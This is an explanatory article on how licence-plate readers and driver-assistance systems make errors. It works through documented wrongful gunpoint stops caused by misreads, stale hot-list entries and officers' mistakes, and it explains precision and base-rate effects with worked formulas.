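# Plate-reader misidentifications and driver-assistance failures as evidence about AI alignment

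## How does a camera image become a police stop or a braking car?

Automated plate readers and driver-assistance systems are two kinds of machine perception in daily use on public roads. A plate reader photographs a licence plate, converts the image into text and compares the text with lists of wanted plates. Police usually call it ALPR in the United States and ANPR in Britain. Driver-assistance features steer, brake or accelerate a car while a human driver remains responsible and must supervise. Both systems do narrow jobs, and their mistakes sometimes hurt people. Wrong plate alerts have led police to hold innocent people at gunpoint. Driver-assistance features have braked hard on clear roads, steered where they should not have, and failed to stop for obstacles.

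The Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020) cites federal figures showing that 93 percent of police departments in US cities of a million people or more ran their own plate readers. Some of those readers could scan nearly 2,000 plates a minute. Most new cars sold in the United States can brake by themselves. Because both technologies are so common, there is a long public record of their errors and of how people responded. That record interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. But it is unclear how much a plate camera can teach anyone about far more capable AI.

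### From plate to stop

Suppose a patrol car drives past a parked car with the invented plate B7G214. AAMVA's *License Plate Reader Program Best Practices Guide* (2025), a handbook from the association of North American motor-vehicle agencies, describes what a plate reader does with such a plate.

The software must first detect that a plate is present. On a moving police car, it searches the video signal, which may contain up to 60 images a second, for anything that could be a plate. Then it must find the plate's exact position in the image. AAMVA considers this one of the hardest steps because bumper stickers and other lettering can be mistaken for a plate. Next, the software separates the characters from the background, pixel by pixel, and character recognition converts each shape into a letter or digit.

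Recognition software typically gives each candidate character a confidence score. The saloon's first character might come out as 55 percent B and 43 percent 8. The guide shows a real plate with just this trouble, where the software could not tell a B from an 8 or a 6 from a G. If the 8 wins, the result is a misread: a reading in which the machine gets a character, or the issuing state, wrong. A vendor or police department can set a minimum score below which the system discards a reading. A low minimum lets more misreads through, and a high one throws away more good readings. (AAMVA also describes confidence ratings for whole matches, though in a chapter it wrote from an AI-generated outline, so that passage is weak evidence of what officers actually see.)

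Some systems take the optional step of identifying which state issued the plate from its logos, graphics and fonts. This has become harder as the number of designs has grown. Seven US states that AAMVA sampled had a total of 1,965 plate designs in 2009 and 3,697 in 2024.

The software then compares the text with a hot list, a database of plates that police want to be alerted to. The basic comparison checks only the plate's characters, not the type of vehicle. If the reader misreads a saloon's plate, B7G214, as 87G214, and 87G214 is listed as belonging to a stolen pickup truck, the software still finds a match.

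A match produces an alert on the screen in the patrol car. The alert typically shows the name of the list, an infrared picture of the plate and a colour picture of the vehicle, so an officer who looks at it can catch a mistaken match. However, the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the city's police inspector general, found that alerts in Los Angeles do not at first show why the plate is on the list, so officers have to look that up.

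The officer has to make two checks, and it is easy to make one and forget the other. The first is whether the plate on the car matches the plate in the alert and the car matches the record. The second is whether police still want the car. For the FBI's national database, the rules on both come from the bureau's operating manual, which Utah's criminal-justice information system, UCJIS, publishes chapter by chapter. UCJIS's *Vehicle File* (2026) requires officers to compare all the identifying data in a response with the suspect vehicle before they do anything further. They must also contact the agency that entered the record and confirm that the theft report still stands. UCJIS's *Introduction* (2026) gives that agency ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour for a routine one. It also states that a hit "alone is not probable cause to arrest".

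The manual requires confirmation of a hit before an arrest or a seizure. Its list of actions that require confirmation does not include the stop itself, though the FBI notes that the list is incomplete. The ten-minute deadline covers cases where the hit is the only basis for detaining a suspect, which suggests that the FBI expects some people to be held at the roadside until the answer arrives. Local policy can be stricter. Los Angeles police, for example, must try to verify an alert before they stop a car.

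The police then make an ordinary stop or a "high-risk" one. In a high-risk stop, Los Angeles officers call for backup, a supervisor and a helicopter. They draw their weapons, take cover behind their own car and order everyone out of the stopped car.

### Who puts a plate on a hot list

The main American source is that national database, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC). The FBI runs it, but local, state and federal agencies enter most of the records and are responsible for their accuracy. To list a car as stolen, an agency needs a theft report. An Alabama state rule (Mitchell, 2025) gives agencies at most 12 hours after the report to make the entry. An overdue rental car can be listed only if there is a police theft report or a warrant. If a thief takes one of a car's two plates, *License Plate File* (UCJIS, 2026) lets police list the number only after the owner promises not to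 drive with the other plate, since doing so would set off alerts.

The agency that listed a car as stolen must cancel the record if the car was never stolen, or clear it once someone recovers the car. If a different agency finds the car, it marks the record as located, and the system retires the record ten days later. If no agency does this, a stolen-car record that includes the vehicle's identification number stays until the end of the fourth year after the year of entry. As a safeguard, agencies must re-check each record when it is 60 to 90 days old, or the system drops it. For car and plate records, however, a state may ask to make that the only check.

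A recovered car remains listed as stolen until somebody sends the message that removes its record. A record that should have been removed but hasn't been is called a stale entry. There can be a further delay between the database and the patrol car, because a plate reader may work from a copy of the database. Nebraska law, as published by FindLaw, requires agencies to update their readers at the start of each shift if updates are available. If an owner collects a recovered car in the middle of a shift, the copy could still list it as stolen.

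The database can also match a correctly read plate to somebody else's car, because it treats some plates that a human would tell apart as the same. NCIC converts every letter O into a zero. It drops hyphens, so plate 1-1568 matches plate 11-568, an example from the FBI's manual. When the record concerns a "felony vehicle", NCIC searches by plate number and ignores the state, and its response includes a caution to verify all data before acting.

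Police also use local lists alongside the national one, and the rules differ even within one city. Los Angeles police cars check plates against three databases. Entries in the California Department of Justice's list stay until police locate the vehicle and the agency that entered it removes it. Manual entries by the Los Angeles police expire after three days, while those by the county sheriff have no automatic expiry. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *5-09/550.50*, a section of its manual, says staff may ask, with their commander's agreement, for plates to be added for gang members or their associates, sex offenders and crime suspects, among others. University of New Haven's *license plate readers* policy also lets authorised users add plates by hand. The Brennan Center notes that private companies and neighbourhood associations can keep their own lists, and that the databases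 behind hot lists can include cars with unpaid parking tickets, so an alert can concern anything from an armed suspect to a parking debt.

### From sensor to brake

A car with driver assistance goes through similar steps many times a second, but a brake or steering motor, rather than an officer, acts on the result.

In a driver-assistance system, a camera behind the windscreen supplies images. Many cars add radar, which sends out radio waves and measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them. Software, usually a neural network trained on labelled road images, then locates cars, cyclists, pedestrians and lane lines. Each detection has a confidence score, as plate characters do. A tracking step links detections from one frame to the next, which removes some of the false detections that appear in only one frame.

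The next step is prediction. For braking, the simplest useful quantity is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres from a stationary van and closing at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) has two seconds left. The braking feature acts when it reaches its decision threshold, meaning that the time to collision is below a limit and the score for the obstacle is high enough.

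The choice of limit is constrained by stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it must begin braking by the time it is *v*/2*a* from collision. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 0.9 seconds at 54 km/h and about 1.9 seconds at 108 km/h. To avoid a crash altogether at higher speeds, the car has to brake on a longer forecast, which is more often wrong because the van might pull away or the "obstacle" might be a shadow. If engineers require more certainty before the car brakes, it makes fewer needless stops but more late ones. Real systems use richer predictions, including whether the driver has already begun to steer, but they still face this trade-off.

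Four driver-assistance features matter here. *Automatic emergency braking* brakes by itself only when it predicts an imminent collision. *Adaptive cruise control* holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down to keep its distance from the car in front. *Lane-keeping* assistance nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line. *Lane-centring* steers continuously to hold the middle of the lane. The two steering features run the same chain as the brakes, except that they predict the car's path relative to the lane and correct it.

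SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale that manufacturers and regulators use for driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. The level depends on which parts of the driving the system does continuously. Emergency braking and lane-keeping nudges last only a moment, so they count as Level 0. Adaptive cruise control or lane-centring alone is Level 1. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, does both for long stretches, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning. The driver may have almost nothing to do for an hour but remains responsible for all of the driving. From Level 3 up, the system also watches the road, under set conditions.

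### Kinds of error and kinds of failure

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive reports something that is not there, such as an alert on a car the police are not looking for, or phantom braking, which is sudden braking when nothing ahead requires it. A false negative misses something that is there, such as a stolen car that passes without an alert or a stopped lorry that the car does not brake for. The invented counts below are for a plate reader that scans 1,000 plates, 50 of them on wanted cars.

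| | Wanted car | Any other car |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 40 | 20 (false positives) |
| **No alert** | 10 (false negatives) | 930 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of wanted cars that the system catches, 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Now suppose the operator raises the minimum confidence score, and the reader sends 30 correct alerts and 5 wrong ones. Precision climbs to 86 percent and recall drops to 60. Which setting is better depends on what a wrong alert costs compared with a missed car, and the counts cannot settle that. (Real traffic holds far fewer wanted cars than one in twenty, which makes precision much harder to achieve.)

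The number of errors also depends on who is counting. When a stolen car has been recovered but its plate is still on the list, an engineer testing character recognition counts the alert as a success because the machine read a listed plate correctly, while the owner counts it as a false positive.

Alignment researchers have terms for that gap. Engineers can't build "what people want" into a machine directly, so they build or tune it to meet a measurable target that stands in for what people want, called a proxy objective. For example, people want a smoke alarm to warn them about dangerous fires, but the alarm's target is smoke. When burnt toast sets it off, the alarm has met its target, but the target differs from what the household wanted, which is a specification failure. When shower steam sets it off, or dust clogs the sensor and it misses real smoke, the alarm has failed to meet its target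 under those conditions, which is a robustness failure. Both false alarms sound the same, but a sensor that is better at telling smoke from steam won't prevent the ones caused by toast.

### Who acts first

A plate reader alerts an officer, who then acts, whereas driver assistance acts first and a person has to correct it. A misread plate does no harm to the driver until an officer relies on it, and the officer can usually look at the plate again before switching on the lights. By the time a driver realises that the car is braking for nothing, it has already slowed, perhaps with a lorry close behind. The driver then has to press the accelerator within a second or so, whereas the officer's urgent query can take ten minutes.

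Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence or to overlook what the system does not flag, can undermine oversight by either the officer or the driver. When the system misses something, the driver is worse off than the officer. An officer who never hears about a stolen car is roughly where police were before plate readers, but a driver whose car is steering towards a barrier it has not detected may get no signal that anything needs correcting.

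## What went wrong in the wrongful stops that plate readers set off?

A wrongful stop can result from a misread plate, a faulty match or an error in the hot list. Sometimes officers had no plate number and searched camera images for a car of the right make and colour. Officers can catch a misread by comparing the plate with the alert, but this check won't show them that a hot-list entry is out of date.

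Most of the recent cases involve fixed roadside cameras from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier. The fullest public list of these cases is the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers, so it is not a neutral source. Police records, court filings and local reporting describe the individual stops in more detail.

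### Misread characters

On April 11, 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, received an alert that a Flock camera had detected a stolen vehicle. The camera had photographed a red Dodge Ram pickup driven by Brandon Upchurch, but the plate number in the alert belonged to a Chevrolet Malibu. The police acknowledged in a briefing published 12 days later, *Albion and Hood K-9 Contact 04/11/2024* (Toledo Police Department, 2024), that the camera had misread the plate and that neither the plate nor the truck was stolen.

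The Institute for Justice describes the error as a 7 read as a 2. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* (2025) prints the stolen plate as JLL 7362 and Upchurch's as JLL 7637, which differ in three places. If the outlet swapped two digits and the stolen plate was really JLL 7632, the plates differ only in the last digit, which fits the Institute's description.

An officer could have noticed that the last digit of the truck's plate didn't match the alert, or that the truck was not a Malibu. The second clue is weaker than it sounds, because thieves move plates between vehicles, and a Malibu's plate on a pickup could look to an officer like further evidence of theft. Toledo's regulations required officers to compare the plate by eye, according to Upchurch's federal complaint, which Atlanta Black Star quotes.

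The complaint alleges that Officer Adrian Wilson skipped this check, took cover behind his car door, pointed his gun at Upchurch and told him to throw out his keys. Wilson then radioed for backup and read out the truck's plate, and the complaint alleges that he knew at that point that it did not match. It also alleges, but only "on information and belief", that the dispatcher's reply confirmed that the truck was not stolen. Wilson carried on because "he believed that there was something more to the situation", and he did not tell the officers who arrived as backup about the mismatch. He fetched his police dog and ordered Upchurch to lie down. Upchurch was filming on his phone and demanding to know why they had stopped him. He was walking towards the grass, about to kneel, when Wilson released the dog.

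The police report, as described by the local television station WTOL, gives a different account. According to the report, Upchurch repeatedly refused to get out of the truck and then walked away from the officers. Wilson feared that Upchurch would run and might have a weapon. The dog took Upchurch to the ground by his right arm. Officers noticed only after the arrest, according to the report, that the plate was "misshapen and angled down" and that the reader had transcribed it incorrectly.

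The two accounts disagree about when the police found the error. The department verbally reprimanded Wilson for failing to verify the plate, which supports the claim that he skipped the check but does not show whether he knew the plate was wrong when he released the dog. Upchurch went to hospital and then spent several hours in jail on charges of resisting arrest and obstruction. Police added a third charge three months later, and all three were dismissed that August.

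In Sherwood, Arkansas, on February 11, 2026, Officer Seth Kinkade received an alert for a stolen plate, APX55Y, on a black Chevrolet Tahoe. He wrote in his incident report, which Carscoops obtained for *Arkansas Police Drew Guns On A Family*, that he "confirmed" the picture of the plate and observed it as APX55Y. The plate was APX55X. A thief could have put the stolen plate on any vehicle, so the car's make and colour could not have helped him much, and he had to rely on telling an X from a Y.

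Kinkade ordered the driver out at gunpoint, and a second officer did the same to the passenger. They handcuffed both adults while the couple's six-week-old baby sat in the back. According to video of the stop described in Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate*, a dispatcher then radioed that the national database held no report on the plate, and Kinkade asked, "Are you sure?" A search for the stolen plate, APX55Y, would almost certainly have returned a report, so somebody had presumably read the family's plate correctly by then. Moments later Kinkade told the driver that the stolen plate ended in a Y.

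In his report, the officer blamed the misreading on a raised and broken plate border, which he told the owner to remove. The Sherwood Police Department (2026) pointed to his inexperience, saying he had only just finished training. It also disclosed that it had been using Flock cameras on a trial basis since January 2023 and was still finalising its written policy on them. The department said it knew of no earlier stop that its officers had based solely on Flock information.

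In Sherwood, and in Toledo if the complaint is right, officers had already drawn their guns when a radio check of the car's actual plate gave the correct result.

Other wrongful stops began with similar misreads. In Española, New Mexico, in 2023, a camera misread the final 2 on a plate as a 7, the reverse of the Toledo error. Officers held the driver, Jaclynn Gonzales, at gunpoint. They handcuffed her 12-year-old sister, according to a lawsuit described in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. Gowri Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, adds that the girl ended up in the back of a patrol car. In Atherton, California, in 2021, a reader confused an H with an M on a plate partly covered in dirt, and police made a man on his way to work lie on his stomach at gunpoint. Nayar also describes a 2009 case in San Francisco in which a reader misread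 a 3 as a 7. Officers made the driver, Denise Green, kneel in handcuffs and took about 20 minutes to discover the mistake.

The camera may have read the plate correctly in one stop that is usually described as a misread. In Morristown, Tennessee, in June 2024, officers held two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched from the car. The Institute for Justice attributes the stop to a camera that read the letter O as a zero. But if the stolen plate was listed in the FBI's database, which treats O and zero as the same character, a correct reading would have produced the same match.

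### Right characters, wrong vehicle

The best-known American case has the same ambiguity. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was with her young daughter, her sister and her nieces. Denverite's *When Aurora police held four children on the ground at gunpoint* (2021) reported that officers approached with their guns out, made the family lie face down on the hot pavement, and kept the four children on the ground for around 15 minutes. The police were looking for a stolen motorcycle from Montana, but Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates.

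The Institute for Justice lists Aurora as a case in which the reader "misread a minivan's license plate". That is probably wrong. Denverite and CBS News describe a match with the Montana motorcycle's plate, and Nayar writes that the system reported the *same* plate number on both vehicles. This account seems to come from the police. A Gizmodo article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes it to them and adds that Gizmodo could not verify it. But the department had little reason to invent it, since a camera misread would have been a better excuse. The institute's entry is a single sentence, and its one-sentence entries contain errors. For example, the institute says the driver in the San Diego case spent nearly a month in jail, but it was a passenger who did.

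If the reader had recorded the Colorado plate as a Montana plate, that would still count as a misread. Plate readers do make that mistake, and Nayar cites a study in which they got the state wrong on one plate in ten. But none of these accounts mentions the reader identifying a state, and the basic comparison between a plate and a hot list uses only the characters. The simplest explanation is that the reader got the characters right, the software matched them, and nobody compared the state or the type of vehicle before the stop.

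Either comparison would have exposed the mistake. Few errors are easier to see than a car in place of a motorcycle. The police chief, Vanessa Wilson, said of the stop that "it was a hit that came through the system" and that there was a picture of the vehicle the officers saw. The picture in an alert is of the passing car, so it would have shown Gilliam's own car and looked like confirmation. The Gizmodo article argued that any such picture should have shown a motorcycle, but officers would have had to look in the theft record to find the word "motorcycle".

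The Aurora department investigated and concluded that its officers had followed their training and its protocols. The city later changed the training to give officers more discretion over suspected stolen vehicles. If the department was right, its officers followed their instructions, unlike Wilson in Toledo, who broke a rule that would have prevented the stop there.

A similar confusion seems to have caused a stop in Sedgwick County, Kansas, in October 2023. According to the Institute for Justice, a Flock camera failed to distinguish a temporary plate from a permanent one, and deputies held a couple at gunpoint.

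### Entries that should not have been on the list

On August 6, 2026, a Flock camera recognised a car heading west on Interstate 94 near Brookfield, Wisconsin, setting off an alert that linked the car to a homicide in neighbouring Milwaukee and an armed suspect. Brookfield officers made a high-risk stop on the motorway, drew their weapons and ordered two people out of the car. The camera had read the plate correctly and the car was the one listed in the alert, but Milwaukee police had already cleared the car and had not removed the alert.

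Police had already arrested the driver, Amber Newell, in July and impounded the car over the same homicide, in which she was not involved, as she told CBS 58 in *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged*. She collected the car two weeks later, and the cameras flagged it straight away. A baby and a 12-year-old were with her when Brookfield police pulled her over.

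CBS 58's *'Constant issue'* quotes body-camera recordings in which Newell told the officers that the car had just come out of police evidence and that she had the papers. One officer explained to her passenger, "They never took it out of the system." Another called it "a constant issue", and a colleague added that this was "the worst one". Newell later said that she had to get pulled over to get out of the system.

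The people involved disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. The headline of Quirk (2026), *Flock system mix-up leads to guns-drawn Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*, attributed it to Flock's system. A Milwaukee police spokesperson called it human error and said that "this was not a Flock issue". Brookfield's police chief, Christopher Garcia, said his officers had not stopped the "wrong" vehicle, since it was the one in the alert (TMJ4, *Brookfield police chief defends officers' high-risk traffic stop based on Flock alert*). Garcia and the spokesperson were both right about their own part of the process. Officers pointed guns at a woman with two children even though the camera had worked and they had found the car it flagged.

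Checking the plate and the car against the alert would not have revealed the mistake, because both matched. Only Milwaukee police could have told the officers that the alert was out of date, and the officers learned this after the stop. They could have asked while following the car, but they would have been waiting for an answer while behind someone they believed was an armed murder suspect.

Stale entries have caused wrongful stops for years. In November 2018, Brian Hofer and his brother were driving to their parents' house for Thanksgiving when a plate reader in Hercules, California, flagged their rental car. The car had been stolen and recovered but was still listed as stolen. Deputies held both brothers at gunpoint. Hofer, who now runs a privacy group, told CBS News that officers must verify matches by hand, but that this isn't enough because a plate can match an incorrect entry. In 2022,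 police in Greenville, South Carolina, detained two women in a recovered rental car that was also still listed as stolen.

Some wrongful stops began with a mistaken entry on a hot list, the list of plates that trigger an alert. The Institute for Justice lists three Colorado cases between August 2025 and April 2026 in which officers put a driver's plate on a Flock hot list by mistake and police stopped the driver repeatedly. A wrong entry produces an alert wherever the car goes until somebody finds and deletes it, whereas a misread depends on dirt, glare or the camera's angle and may not recur at the next camera. In Española, within about a month of the sisters' stop, officers entered incorrect information and held a 17-year-old at gunpoint on his way home from school, according to the institute. CBS News reports that they had mistaken his car for one linked to a series of armed robberies.

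The institute also found cases in which officers had deliberately entered several variations of one plate, partly to allow for misreads. This makes the plate reader less likely to miss the wanted car, but each variation may be someone else's real plate.

### Searching without a plate

The San Diego case began on November 26, 2025, when a man with a handgun tried to steal a car in the Golden Hill district. Ten minutes later officers tried to stop a red Alfa Romeo, which fled down the wrong side of the road, reached 100 miles an hour and got away. Nobody had a clear view of its plate, so police started without a plate number.

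Flock's cameras record a car's make, model and colour as well as its plate, so police can search for a type of car. Their search returned a picture of a red Alfa Romeo with tinted windows. According to Times of San Diego, which obtained the police reports and the men's legal claims against the city, the camera was in Old Town, five miles from Golden Hill, and took the picture 23 seconds after officers first tried to stop the fleeing car. To be the same car, the Alfa Romeo would have had to travel at about 780 miles an hour. A detective who had been in the chase still said he "recognized" it from its red paint and black windows.

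An officer in Old Town then saw three men leave the car and walk into a cigar lounge. The officer thought one of them, a passenger named Hugo Parra, fitted the gunman's description, except that his hooded sweatshirt was white and the gunman's had been grey. Police arrested all three men and brought the victim to look at them. He picked out Parra: "I know, because the jacket and the beard. The skin color." The victim was choosing among men whom police had already picked out with the help of the picture, so his identification was not independent support for the camera match.

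The image came with everything needed to rule the car out. Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026) focuses on the timestamp. Officers found no weapon in the car, and the three men said they had not been in Golden Hill. In their legal claims, the men point out that they had passed several other Flock cameras on the way to the lounge, so the same network could have supported their story. The driver, Ariel Beltran, got out on bail the next day and spent several days calling and emailing the detective. Parra stayed in jail for nearly a month before prosecutors dropped the charges.

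The camera does not appear to have made an error. It took an accurate picture of a red Alfa Romeo and recorded the time and place. The picture could not show whether this was the car the officers were looking for. The time and place were relevant to that question, but the officers disregarded them.

Detroit police made much the same mistake in 2023. They knew the car used in a shooting was a Dodge Charger, so they used plate readers to list the Chargers in the area. One, which a camera had recorded two miles away, belonged to Isoke Robinson. Officers went to her house, handcuffed her, put her two-year-old son in the back of a patrol car and impounded the Charger for three weeks. According to Nayar, the car in the shooting was missing a fog light, and no officer checked Robinson's fog lights.

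The longest detentions came from this kind of investigation. The Institute for Justice's list includes four people who spent 12 days or more in jail: a doctoral student in Atlanta (30 days), two people in Florida (12 and 13 days), and Parra. In all four cases, police had used camera images to connect a car to an earlier crime or chase. Most stops that began with a misread plate ended at the roadside, and the longest, in Toledo, led to several hours in jail. This is probably because police can catch a misread by reading the plate again, but if they never had the plate number of the car they wanted, they can't use an innocent driver's plate to rule that driver out.

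### How many cases there are

In a review published in July 2026, the Institute for Justice found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. It attributed about a third to machine error and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at someone before they realised the mistake.

The list has since grown to 37 entries. One, for Roseville, California, is a count of alerts over two years rather than a stop. The table sorts the other 36 by their one-sentence descriptions, except that it doesn't count Aurora as a misread.

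| What went wrong | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The reader got a character wrong | 9 | Toledo, Sherwood, Española (the sisters) |
| The state or type of plate differed | 2 | Aurora, Sedgwick County |
| Police had not removed an old entry | 4 | Brookfield, Hercules |
| Police had entered wrong details | 5 | Colorado (three drivers), Española (the student) |
| Police picked the wrong car or person, or the description is too short to tell | 16 | San Diego, Detroit |

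These proportions are rough. The categories of machine and human error also overlap, because in every misread that led to a stop, an officer failed to catch it in time. After a six-month investigation, CBS News concluded that the mistakes often come from a mixture of machine and human or administrative error. That description fits Toledo and Sherwood better than either label alone.

CBS News verified more than a dozen wrongful stops. Its count gives little independent support to the institute's larger number, because the institute built its list partly from the CBS tally and an earlier one by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Hercules stop, the Aurora stop and the two Española stops appear in both the CBS report and the institute's list.

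The Institute for Justice collected its cases from media reports and court records. It counts only fixed cameras, excluding readers mounted on patrol cars, traffic cameras and toll cameras. It also runs a wider database of plate-reader abuse, which mostly involves officers looking up people they know. In *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), the institute asks the public to send in incidents it has missed.

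A list made this way can show that wrongful stops happen and how, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of stops that began with an alert, which hardly anyone publishes. The institute found only one place, Oak Park in Illinois, that issued regular reports on such errors. The list's count of wrongful stops is also far too low. An audit in Los Angeles found that police had wrongly investigated 161 people over apparently stolen cars in two months, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. That is about six times the number of cases the institute listed for the whole country since 2018, and none of those cases were from Los Angeles.

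The cases that reach the list are probably not typical. A driver stopped for ten minutes by a polite officer rarely calls a reporter or a lawyer, but a family held at gunpoint may call both. So the "nearly two-thirds" figure for drawn guns describes the cases that became public, and the share among all wrongful stops is likely to be lower. The share on the list has already shifted as the list has grown. The descriptions of the 36 cases mention guns in 17, just under half, though some may leave them out. The rise in cases since 2023 doesn't prove that the readers are getting worse, because there are now many more cameras and more journalists looking for mistakes.

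Flock Safety has defended both its cameras and its training. When Business Insider asked about the misreads in Roseville, a spokeswoman cited the city's "particularly unique deployment", with older hardware and cameras placed higher and further from the cars than the company usually recommends (reproduced in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*). After police stopped two motoring journalists in Range Rover test cars, the company said it tries to train officers to check that the plate they see is the one they are looking for (quoted in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*).

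This is good advice, and following it would very likely have spared Upchurch. But Kinkade reported that he had made that check. In Aurora the characters would have matched, in Brookfield the whole plate did, and in San Diego there was no plate to compare. After Newell's second arrest, 12 members of Milwaukee's city council asked their police chief for two other things: that police remove alerts promptly, and that a person verify an alert before it contributes to a high-risk stop.

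## How can an accurate plate reader send mostly wrong alerts?

Police are looking for very few of the cars that pass a plate reader. Even if the reader rarely makes mistakes, it scans so many innocent drivers' plates that its false alerts can outnumber its correct ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, where the base rate is the share of passing cars that are wanted.

### From a misread to a false alert

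Let *w* be the share of passing cars that are wanted, *r* the share of plates the machine reads correctly, and *m* the share it misreads. Let *h* be the chance that a misread plate matches another plate on the hot list. I assume for now that the list is accurate.

A correct alert requires a wanted car and a correct reading, which happens on a share *wr* of all passes. A false alert requires a car that is not wanted, a misread, and some bad luck, because the wrong text has to match somebody else's plate on the list. That happens on a share (1 − *w*)*mh*. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore

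precision = *wr* / (*wr* + (1 − *w*)*mh*)

(This leaves out the rare wanted car whose plate the machine turns into a different wanted plate.)

This example applies the formula to invented numbers. A city's cameras scan a million passing cars, and one in 10,000, or 100 in total, is wanted. The plate reader gets 93 percent of plates right, so it sends 93 correct alerts. It also misreads about 70,000 of the 999,900 other plates, but almost all of those misreads match no listed plate and trigger no alert. If one misread in 1,000 does match a listed plate, the police get 70 false alerts. If one in 300 does, they get about 233. The table repeats the calculation for a reader that gets 99 percent of plates right.

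| Plates read correctly | Misreads that match the list | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 70 | 57% |
| 93% | 1 in 300 | 93 | 233 | 29% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 1 in 300 | 99 | 33 | 75% |

The better reader finds only six more wanted cars, but it makes a seventh as many misreads and so sends a seventh as many false alerts. Even at 99 percent accuracy, though, most alerts can be false. If only one car in 100,000 is wanted and one misread in 300 matches a wanted plate, the same reader sends about 10 correct alerts and 33 false ones per million reads, and its precision falls to 23 percent.

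When wanted cars are rare, the ratio of correct to false alerts is very nearly (*r*/*m*) × (*w*/*h*). The first factor depends on the camera and its software, and the second on the traffic and the hot list. If a misread plate were no more likely to be on the list than a passing car is to be wanted, *w* and *h* would cancel out, and about 93 percent of the alerts from a reader with 93 percent accuracy would be correct. Alerts can be mostly wrong when *h* is much larger than *w*. It usually should be, because a hot list includes cars stolen hundreds of miles away that will never pass this camera, and a misread can match any of them.

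Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in 2020 that its cameras watched for about a quarter of a million wanted vehicles, in a remark quoted by the ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so *h*, the chance that a misread matches the list, would be about 1 in 1,200 if the misread produced a typical American plate. Local lists would raise *h*, and so would software that ignores the issuing state.

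An early trial suggests a higher figure. According to TheBlaze (2014), three readers in Menlo Park, California, captured about 260,000 plates and produced 141 hits, and a police staff report called the "vast majority" of those hits false reads. If that means at least 100, there was at least one false hit for every 2,600 plates. If the readers misread one plate in ten, about one misread in 260 matched the list. This estimate is rough because nobody reported how often those readers misread plates, but it makes one in 300 look like a reasonable number to try.

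### Why misreads are not random

The formula treats every misread as a draw from the same lottery. In reality cameras tend to make the same mistakes again and again.

Plate readers confuse characters that look alike, as in Toledo and Española. Confusing a 2 with a 7 usually gives another plausible plate, and often a real one, because states issue many plates in sequence. If the software swapped characters at random, much of the text would not fit a real plate format and could not match anything. Officers further raise the odds of a match when they enter several variations of a wanted plate.

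Some drivers are also much more likely than others to trigger wrong alerts, which an average value of *h* doesn't show. One Roseville driver's plate differed from a listed plate by a single digit, and cameras read its 9 as an 8 at least six times, according to TechSpot. Most drivers' misread plates match nothing on the list, but this misread would match every time until somebody removed the other plate.

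TechSpot adds that such errors are more likely when the image is blurry or when a tree or plate frame covers part of the plate. Because a frame moves with the car, waiting for a second camera to agree before sending an alert is less effective than it would be if errors were independent. At a 7 percent misread rate, two independent readings in a row would both be wrong less than half a percent of the time. But if the frame makes a 9 look like an 8, the second camera may well make the same mistake.

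Roseville's officers have learned to ignore alerts for that driver's plate. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* points out that somebody might steal that car. Officers might then ignore a correct alert.

Making the comparison stricter would also reduce false alerts, by lowering *h*. Flock's cameras already record a car's make and colour. Suppose the software sent an alert only if the make also matched the theft record, and one car in ten matched by chance. In the second row of the table, false alerts would fall from 233 to about 23, and precision would rise from 29 to 80 percent, without any improvement in reading plates. But police would miss some stolen plates that thieves had moved to other cars. In two months, Los Angeles police recovered 24 stolen plates from vehicles that nobody had reported stolen, compared with 337 stolen cars,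 so the loss would perhaps not be large.

### Roseville's count

The best public count of misreads comes from Roseville, a city near Sacramento. In 2023 and 2024, its Flock cameras sent police 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles, about two a day. The police department checked them and found that 1,011, or 71 percent, were misreads and the other 416 were correct matches. The department says none of the misreads led to a stop or arrest, because its staff must verify each alert before officers stop anyone.

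Roseville's 71 percent is the share of alerts that were misreads, not the share of all plates the cameras misread. Several headlines confused the two, including Jalopnik's, which said the cameras read plates correctly only 29 percent of the time, and Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). A misread becomes an alert only if it matches the hot list, so the figure leaves out the great majority of readings. Cameras that read 93 percent of plates correctly would produce Roseville's result if a misread were about 32 times as likely to match the list as a passing car was to be wanted. At 99 percent accuracy, the ratio would have to be about 240. The first ratio is easy to believe and the second is harder, although a few plates that cameras repeatedly misread could raise the ratio considerably.

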